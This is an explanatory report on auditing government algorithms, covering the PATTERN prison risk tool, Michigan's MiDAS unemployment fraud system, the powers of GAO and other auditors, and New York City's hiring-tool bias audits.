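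An AUC does not show how many people end up on the wrong side of the line between lower and higher risk. The fourth review also reported error rates over three years, counting a rearrest or a return to custody as general reoffending and a rearrest for violence as violent reoffending:

| Score | Share of higher-risk people who did not reoffend | Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | Share of reoffenders rated lower risk |
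|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 32% | 29% | 30% |
| Men, violent | 68% | 38% | 22% |
| Women, general | 39% | 11% | 64% |
| Women, violent | 82% | 7% | 76% |

On the general score alone, about 5,400 men were in the higher-risk group but did not reoffend. Under the current rules, a similar prisoner could miss five days of credit a month. The results for violence among women are the worst in the table, but they are based on only 285 women who were rearrested for violence.

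PATTERN also overstated the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, who were more likely to reoffend at the same general score. The reviewers had found this before, including in the tool's early versions. In April 2022 the attorney general changed the cutoffs between risk levels, which reduced the racial impact. New cutoffs can give more people the extra credits, but the same score would still correspond to different risks in different groups.

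One possible remedy is to predict reconviction instead of rearrest, since an arrest can reflect where police patrol as well as what someone did. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to obtain the necessary data. When the fourth review came out in August 2024, nobody knew when the data would be ready.

### Errors that the PATTERN reviews found

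The first review, in January 2021, found mistakes in how the developers had scored, coded and defined some of PATTERN's items. The Bureau of Prisons corrected the typing errors on its forms, but the department put off recalculating the points for each item until it had consulted an independent committee and other interested parties. It formally adopted the rebuilt tool, version 1.3, in April 2022, so for 15 months after the review, prisoners' scores depended on points that the developers had calculated from faulty data. The rebuild neither fixed nor worsened the racial differences.

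A smaller mismatch remained in 2024. The reviewers validated PATTERN on the assumption that people waiting for a place in a high school equivalency class were not yet participating, but the Bureau counts them as participants. This probably changes few risk levels, but it means the Bureau is using a slightly different tool from the one the reviewers validated.

The reviews are also slow because the reviewers wait three years to see who reoffends. The newest evidence in August 2024 concerned people who had left prison almost five years earlier. When those people left, the Bureau had not yet begun scoring everyone in custody, so the reviewers calculated their scores afterwards from old records. This is a fair test of the formula, but it can't show whether staff fill in the form correctly today or whether the credits have changed how people behave.

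It is unclear whether the department published another review in 2025 or 2026. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), a journal article, tested the same qualities of the tool. It is not an independent check, because two of its three authors are the official reviewers, and it does not show that the yearly reviews have continued.

Despite these faults, the process worked as monitoring should. Someone with access to the data and code looked for errors, published what they found and got the tool changed.

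### MiDAS: fraud findings without a person

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

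MiDAS compared claims with records from employers and other agencies. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Some answers, or a failure to answer, led automatically to a finding of fraud. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeal decision on the claimants' allegations, adds that many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. Most claimants learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

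Some of the discrepancies came from income spreading, which divides a person's earnings evenly over a period. For example, a person might earn $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lose their job and claim benefits for the second half. Income spreading would count this as $500 a week for the whole quarter, so the person would appear to have been working while claiming benefits.

MiDAS followed decision trees that people had written, so it might not count as AI under M-25-21, but an auditor would ask the same questions about it as about an AI system.

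The error rate usually cited for MiDAS, 93 percent, is the share of reviewed fraud findings that were false. It does not cover claimants whom MiDAS never accused. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported that MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015 and that an initial state review found this rate. Justia, crediting the state's auditor general, puts the number of reviewed findings at 22,000, which would mean about 20,500 were wrong. Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, which must include cases outside the 22,000.

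The agency took back benefits, added penalties, garnished wages and seized tax refunds. According to Carr, people lost homes and cars, went bankrupt, and were still failing credit checks years later.

### The warnings about MiDAS

Several people were in a position to notice the problem. The 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes what each of them did. The court had to read the evidence in the claimants' favor, so its account is not a set of trial findings.

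The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions managed the project. The state relied on CSG's expertise to write the request for bids, which required a system able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG recommended spreading income when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good information. It also recommended a clearer questionnaire, but the agency ignored that recommendation. CSG monitored the system's performance after launch, and the court thought this should have alerted the firm to the problem.

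FAST Enterprises configured the software and trained the staff. It had agreed to make the system comply with federal and state law, and after launch it was responsible for keeping the system working as expected.

A lawyer who led the agency's policy group said he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. He and a colleague also looked into a complaint that the agency treated every overpayment as fraud, and concluded that it didn't. The agency's director received updates every week or two and later testified that apart from the odd hiccup "it did what we thought it was to do". In August 2015, after staff told the director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, the agency switched off the automatic decisions, which had been running for 22 months. That November, the US Labor Department concluded that the decisions had violated federal rules.

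The director's answer points to a weakness of incident reports. MiDAS reliably carried out a bad design, so a vendor watching for crashes would have had nothing to report. Checking MiDAS against the agency's own records would not have helped much either. The system recorded people as fraudulent when they failed to reply, so it would have looked very accurate.

Checking individual files would have exposed the problem with little effort. If 93 percent of findings were false, someone who picked ten at random and phoned the claimants and employers would probably have found that about nine were wrong.

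### Who paid for MiDAS

In February 2017 the state reached the first settlement, in a suit by the United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several claimants. WKAR's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reported that, according to the state, the deal codified the practices the state had adopted after ending automatic decisions.

The main claim for money was *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a 2015 class action. The state fought it until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could seek compensation. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. CBS News' *Michigan to pay $20M to people wrongly accused of fraud* reported that lawmakers had set aside the money, so taxpayers bore the cost. According to Bridge Michigan, more than 3,000 people shared the settlement, which works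 out at roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Most of the people wrongly accused got nothing from it, partly because, according to Michigan Public (2022), it covered only those from whom the state first took money after a certain date. The state had separately reimbursed some people for lost benefits.

The other suit, *Cahoo*, was against the vendors and agency staff. FAST argued that the agency had made the decisions and that FAST had followed instructions in good faith. In 2021 the district court refused to dismiss the claims against either company. It reasoned that wrongful findings were a foreseeable result of the companies' work, even if the agency made the final decisions.

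The district court refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, which left four people. Sutton (2023), writing for the federal appeals court in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, held that the two remaining officials were immune because the agency had sent these four claimants notices and offered appeals before it took their money, and no earlier case clearly established that this was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

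*Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that the claimants dropped their claims against the vendors in January 2024, before trial, after reaching a settlement. The settlement was for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies denied responsibility, and FAST's lawyers stated that the claimants had conceded the point.

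The vendors paid less than 1 percent of what the state paid. They paid more per person, about $45,000, so the total was small mostly because the class action failed. A vendor can't count on another class action failing, and the 2021 ruling gives future claimants an argument. But one trial court's ruling before a settlement is weak protection for an agency that expects its vendor to share the cost. The state also had to pay for a new system, under a contract with Deloitte that Bridge Michigan valued at $78 million.

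Two companies and several officials each had some part in overseeing MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, but apparently none of them was responsible for checking a random sample of adverse decisions each month. The claimants paid first and waited nearly nine years for the class settlement. An agency can reduce this risk by specifying in the contract who does these monthly checks and who pays to reopen the cases if the software was at fault.

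### The shortage of staff

Monitoring AI systems and acting on faults takes people, and federal agencies have fewer of them than before. On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

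Rojas was discussing AI agents that work on IT systems and networks, and did not mention decisions about benefits. He would let agents run without human involvement only if they had minimal privileges, a good risk framework and continuous monitoring of the network. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. The remark about staffing is unusually frank, but it comes from one official and doesn't show how short-staffed agencies are in general.

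His substitute could work for networks, where an agent that opens the wrong file leaves a technical trace. It works much less well for benefits, because the wrongful suspension of an honest claimant looks the same in a log as a correct one, and someone has to read the claimant's file to tell them apart.

The benefits agency can estimate the staff time this would take. If a caseworker needs an hour to read a flagged claim properly, 140 flags a month would take 140 hours, a little less than one full-time job. Investigating 250 random unflagged claims a month at three hours each would take 750 hours, or nearly five full-time jobs. The random checks are the easiest to cut because no claimant complains when they stop.

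If the agency can afford only one caseworker, that person should read the flagged claims before any payment stops. The agency will then know very little about the fraud it misses. If it can't afford one, it should not suspend anyone's payments based on the score.

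## Who audits from outside, and with what powers

Outside auditors are needed when an agency lacks the staff to check its own decisions or doesn't want to. They differ greatly in what they can demand, and few have both independence and access. A journalist is independent of the agency but can't make it open its files, while a firm the agency hires can see the files but is less independent because it wants to be hired again.

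### What each kind of auditor can demand

The first two rows of the table describe US federal law.

| Auditor | Who appoints and pays it | Records it can compel from the agency | Records it can compel from the vendor | Must it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The president appoints its head for 15 years, with the Senate's consent; Congress pays | Nearly all, by suing if necessary | Existing records that directly concern most larger contracts | It publishes nearly everything that isn't classified or sensitive |
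| Inspector general | The president or the agency head appoints; Congress pays | Nearly all | Documents, by subpoena | Generally yes, except for confidential material |
| Other national, state or city audit office | Usually a legislature or the voters; taxpayers pay | Usually all, under local law | Depends on local law and the contract | Usually |
| Firm under contract | Whoever hires it | Only what the contract grants | Only what the contract grants | Only if a law or the contract says so |
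| Academic researcher | A university or a grant-giver | Only what public records law grants | None | No |
| Journalist | A news organization | Only what public records law grants | None | No |

GAO has limited access to AI vendors' records. Federal contract law lets it examine a contractor's or subcontractor's records if they directly pertain to the contract, but GAO can't make a company create a record that it wouldn't normally keep. If the vendor of the fictional fraud software never measured its error rate on disability claims, GAO can't order it to start. Auditors have mostly used this right of access to check costs and payments, so a vendor might dispute that the right covers training data.

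An inspector general can subpoena documents from the vendor and from the model's developer, even if the developer has no contract with the agency. But most inspectors general can't compel a company's engineers to answer questions, and an engineer may be the only person who knows what a field in the log means.

Inspectors general are also easier to remove than GAO's head. The president can dismiss presidentially appointed inspectors general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

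Firms under contract often get better access than researchers or journalists, because the client wants the report. Definitions differ on whether their work counts as a third-party audit. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) classifies any audit done together with the developer as an "internal" or "second-party" audit, even if the auditor is independent. It contrasts these with adversarial audits, which are done at a distance from the developer. An agency that receives a report labeled "independent audit" should therefore find out who paid for the work and who supplied the data.

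Researchers and journalists choose their own questions and have no client, but they need patience and the agency's goodwill to get access. Reporters took nearly two years to get Rotterdam's welfare model, and an agency with something to hide is less likely to cooperate.

### The methods of audit offices

GAO's *An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (2021) is the main American guide to auditing government AI. GAO based it on a forum of experts, a literature review and interviews, including with officials from inspectors general's offices. It has 31 key practices under four principles. Each practice comes with questions to ask, procedures for the auditor and types of evidence to collect. Here is how an auditor might apply the principles to the fraud software:

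| Principle | Key practices | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Who may switch the software off, and a written specification to compare it with |
| Data | 8 | Where the training claims came from, and which data feeds the live system depends on |
| Performance | 9 | Results against measures the agency defined precisely, for each component and for the whole system |
| Monitoring | 5 | A written limit for drift, and a record of what staff did when the software crossed it |

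The framework deals well with two problems that agencies often miss. It separates the performance of components from that of the whole system, including human supervision, so an auditor who follows it has to assess more than the model. The auditor also examines whether, and under what conditions, the agency may expand a system beyond its current use.

Participants in GAO's forum thought that outside assessors should get test results, change logs, records of key design choices and a copy of the model or its code. That is far more than federal purchasing policy now requires vendors to promise. But agencies don't have to follow GAO's framework, and they set their own measures and limits under it. An auditor can criticize the benefits agency for having no limit on wrongful flags, but the framework gives no number to hold the agency to.

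European audit offices wrote their own guidance on auditing machine learning because little existed. Norway's audit office developed a joint white paper with its counterparts in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. According to the article, most machine learning audits are expected to be performance audits, which check whether a program works well, or compliance audits, which check whether it follows the rules. Models are usually part of larger computer systems, so auditors also need ordinary IT audit methods. For the fraud software, that would include checking who can change the cutoff of 80 and whether the system records the change.

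The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, comes with an audit catalogue that it describes as a working tool. The five audit offices involved drew on their experience of auditing conventional software projects, on pilot audits of AI and on research.

Two of the problems they identified are very familiar from purchased systems. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the UK's National Audit Office, explains that developers often concentrate on improving one numerical score and neglect compliance, transparency and fairness. The fraud software's 94 percent accuracy is one such score. The second problem is that the people who build a model almost never own it within the decision process, and the owners may not communicate what they need. When an agency buys through a vendor, the requirements have to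 pass through one more company.

The Dutch national audit office developed its own framework for auditing algorithms as demand for oversight grew. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* describes how public debate intensified after a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a fraud detection system, breached European law. In 2022 the office used its framework to examine nine algorithms the Dutch government was using, and six did not meet its basic requirements. That audit is still one of the best examples of what an audit office can do, because it examined particular systems and not only policies.

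The joint white paper first came out in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. A 2025 article, *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing AI algorithms*, finds a gap in existing audit processes and proposes a framework for national audit offices that covers generative AI and a system's whole life cycle.

### Recent audits in New York

Recent audits by public offices have mostly looked at how governments manage AI. In April 2025 New York's elected state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how four state agencies oversaw their AI. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* lists them as the Office for the Aging, the prison service, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Department of Transportation. The audit found that each agency had its own approach, with major gaps in compliance, training and risk management.

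Public Personnel Law (2025) quotes DiNapoli as finding that the state did too little to make sure its AI systems were "reliable and accurate", and had no list of the AI it was using. The uses included monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driver's license applications. The finding is serious, but it concerns missing checks, so a prisoner whom the phone software wrongly reported would still not know how often such errors happen.

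A later audit by the comptroller's office covered New York City. One of the issues, City & State (2026) reported in August, was that the city relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city's technology office replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. That doesn't answer the criticism, because the count excludes any tools that agencies didn't report.

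Audits that follow one deployed system in detail are much rarer. Galdón-Clavell, who conducted one in Barcelona, found comparatively few independent evaluations of public systems in use.

### When agencies withhold records from GAO

An auditor with a legal right to records may still not get them. GAO reported on such a case in September 2026, though it concerned access to data systems, not the performance of AI. Democratic members of Congress had asked what the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration program to modernize federal technology and cut costs, could do in agencies' computer systems. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) covers six agencies and took 18 months.

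| Agency | What GAO received | What GAO did not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Levels of access to eight systems; proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training | Proof of training for the others |
| Department of Education | Security rules signed by five of six team members | The sixth signature; details of the level of access |
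| Securities and Exchange Commission | Proof of one background check in progress and one from 2017 | Whether the person checked in 2017 had passed |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information on access | Anything on security controls |
| Small Business Administration | No response on access or controls | Everything requested on both |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | No response on access or controls | Everything requested on both |

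Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). The general counsel of one, NOAA, argued that GAO lacked the power to audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a congressional committee (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*). The argument looks weak, because federal law lets GAO's head start an evaluation on their own initiative, so it shouldn't matter who suggested it.

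Other agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained this kind of information for other cybersecurity audits and kept it as confidential as the agency must. The consumer bureau also complained of an "undue burden". GAO has had other such disputes. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reported that GAO's general counsel had told employees about "outright denials", some for records that agencies used to hand over without trouble.

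GAO can sue for records, but a lawsuit is slow and uncertain. In the best-known case, over Vice President Cheney's energy task force, a court dismissed GAO's suit in 2002 without deciding whether it was entitled to the records. In the DOGE review, where records were missing, GAO did what auditors usually do and reported that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the agencies had protected their systems. Because nobody could check, readers of the report cannot tell whether anything went wrong.

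GAO can identify specific failures when it has enough information. In April 2026 it reported that the Treasury's payments bureau had not fully put the necessary controls in place, and that this had led to a DOGE team member failing to secure information properly. By September the bureau had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations, and GAO can't force it to.

An agency that wanted to keep GAO from examining a fraud score could use the same tactics, and it could also cite the vendor's trade secrets. The agency's contract with the vendor can at least remove that excuse by letting GAO and the inspector general see everything the agency may see.

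### New York City's hiring-tool audits

Contracted firms can have trouble getting data too, and their independence is in doubt when the audited party chooses and pays them. New York City's Local Law 144 is an example. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates about the tool. The law mainly concerns private employers, so it is only indirect evidence about government systems. But it was the first law to create a market for outside audits of AI, and researchers have studied the results closely.

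Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under Local Law 144 for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law requires auditors to have no financial stake in the product or the employer's results, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. It covers race and sex but not age or disability. It also sets no minimum score, so an employer whose tool selects Black applicants half as often as white applicants complies by publishing that figure, though it might well lose a lawsuit under other laws.

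Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment, which depends on how much weight the employer gives the output. Two companies using the same product could reach opposite conclusions. Federal agencies can similarly argue about what makes an output "a principal basis" for a decision.

This discretion makes the compliance figures hard to interpret. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 (under 5 percent) had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Galdón-Clavell describes the 18 as 5 percent of covered employers, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 were covered. Wright and colleagues call the problem "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, decided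 that its tool was exempt or had no such tool.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one.

A few of the audits were close to meaningless. The law lets an auditor use test data if there isn't enough real data, and auditors did so in 16 percent of the reports. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are about the same on average for every group, so such a test would find little or no bias in any product.

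Most reports used real data, but not necessarily the employer's own. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the company that posted the report. Employers can set different cutoffs for the same tool, so an audit of pooled data may not accurately describe any one employer's use of it. A government agency would have a similar problem if it relied on a fraud-score audit commissioned by another state's unemployment office.

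Missing data were a bigger problem. Some applicants did not have their race or sex on record in 83 percent of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 men (45 percent) and 80 of 200 women (40 percent). The ratio is 0.89, comfortably above the common benchmark of 0.80. Now suppose that the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere between these limits:

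- **If the tool rejected all 100:** 80 ÷ 300 = 27 percent, for a ratio of 0.59
- **If the tool selected all 100:** 180 ÷ 300 = 60 percent, for a ratio of 1.33

By this method, the true values of 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. That is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent, which is still too high for an auditor to announce that a tool has passed.

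One auditor gave passing marks in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no failing marks in this firm's published audits. The firm may have been lenient with its clients, but a company that got a bad result could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it, and the audit would then have stayed unpublished. Either way, the published audits probably give too favorable a picture.

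The rules allowed much of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may even leave out certain time periods, as long as the report discloses this. Groves and colleagues also found that auditors had enormous difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law puts no duty on the vendor, so even a fully independent auditor may have to work with whatever the vendor is willing to send.

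### The State Comptroller's review

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

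The auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it had not examined why it received so few.

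The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. They found at least 17 potential violations, where the department had found one problem. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but had made little use of either.

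The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had only enough resources to respond to complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of bias audits with the technology office's help. But it declined to look for violations proactively or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

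Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement as a result. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain business from stronger enforcement. DCI produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. But the department won't look for violations, so it seems unlikely to worry many employers.

### Remedies for weak independence

The cheapest remedy is to publish all audits in one place. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers often replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. They recommend that companies submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep all the audits online in a standard format. This wouldn't make auditors more independent, but it would let outsiders compare their work and notice an audit firm that never fails anyone.

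Accreditation would go further. Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, whereas finance has standards of practice and an oversight body that deals with malpractice. A similar body for AI auditors could ban random test data and revoke the license of any firm that used it. But licensed auditors could still depend on payments from the organizations they audit. Arthur Andersen was licensed, and paid by Enron, when it approved Enron's misleading accounts. Strict entry rules could also protect the firms already in the market, where three auditors produced 56 percent of the New York reports. If agencies opened their files only to accredited auditors, they could shut out the reporters who found so much in Rotterdam and Amsterdam.

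Assigning auditors deals with the payment problem directly and has the best evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the assignment alone contributed. Auditors of AI also have nothing as simple to recheck as a pollution reading, unless the agency has kept closed cases with known outcomes.

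Assigning auditors would be fairly easy for government systems, because public money pays for the audit anyway. A central office could choose the auditor for each high-impact system and charge the agency a fixed fee. The agency could then not pick a lenient firm, and the firm would have no reason to please the agency. The central office would also need to be independent, which is difficult when the White House wants agencies to adopt AI quickly.

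Publicly funded permanent audit offices have no paying client, but they depend on politicians for their funding. In 2025 a House committee voted to cut GAO's budget by about half, although Congress did not adopt the cut. Funding also doesn't help if agencies refuse to answer auditors' questions. GAO spent 18 months on the DOGE review and still could not establish the basic facts.

Researchers mostly need protection from lawsuits and prosecution. Some American academics who wanted to test hiring websites with fake profiles feared that breaking the sites' terms of service would be a crime under the federal hacking law. A federal court ruled in 2020 that it would not be, but a company can still sue for breach of contract. A clear legal exemption for good-faith research would help people test a public chatbot or a hiring site. It would do little for the disability claimants, because no outsider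 can send test cases to a fraud score that runs inside an agency. Researchers would also need a right of access, like the one the European Union gives approved researchers to data from the largest online platforms. Without such a right, an agency can still run the researchers' tests on its own data, as Amsterdam did, provided it doesn't choose which results they publish.
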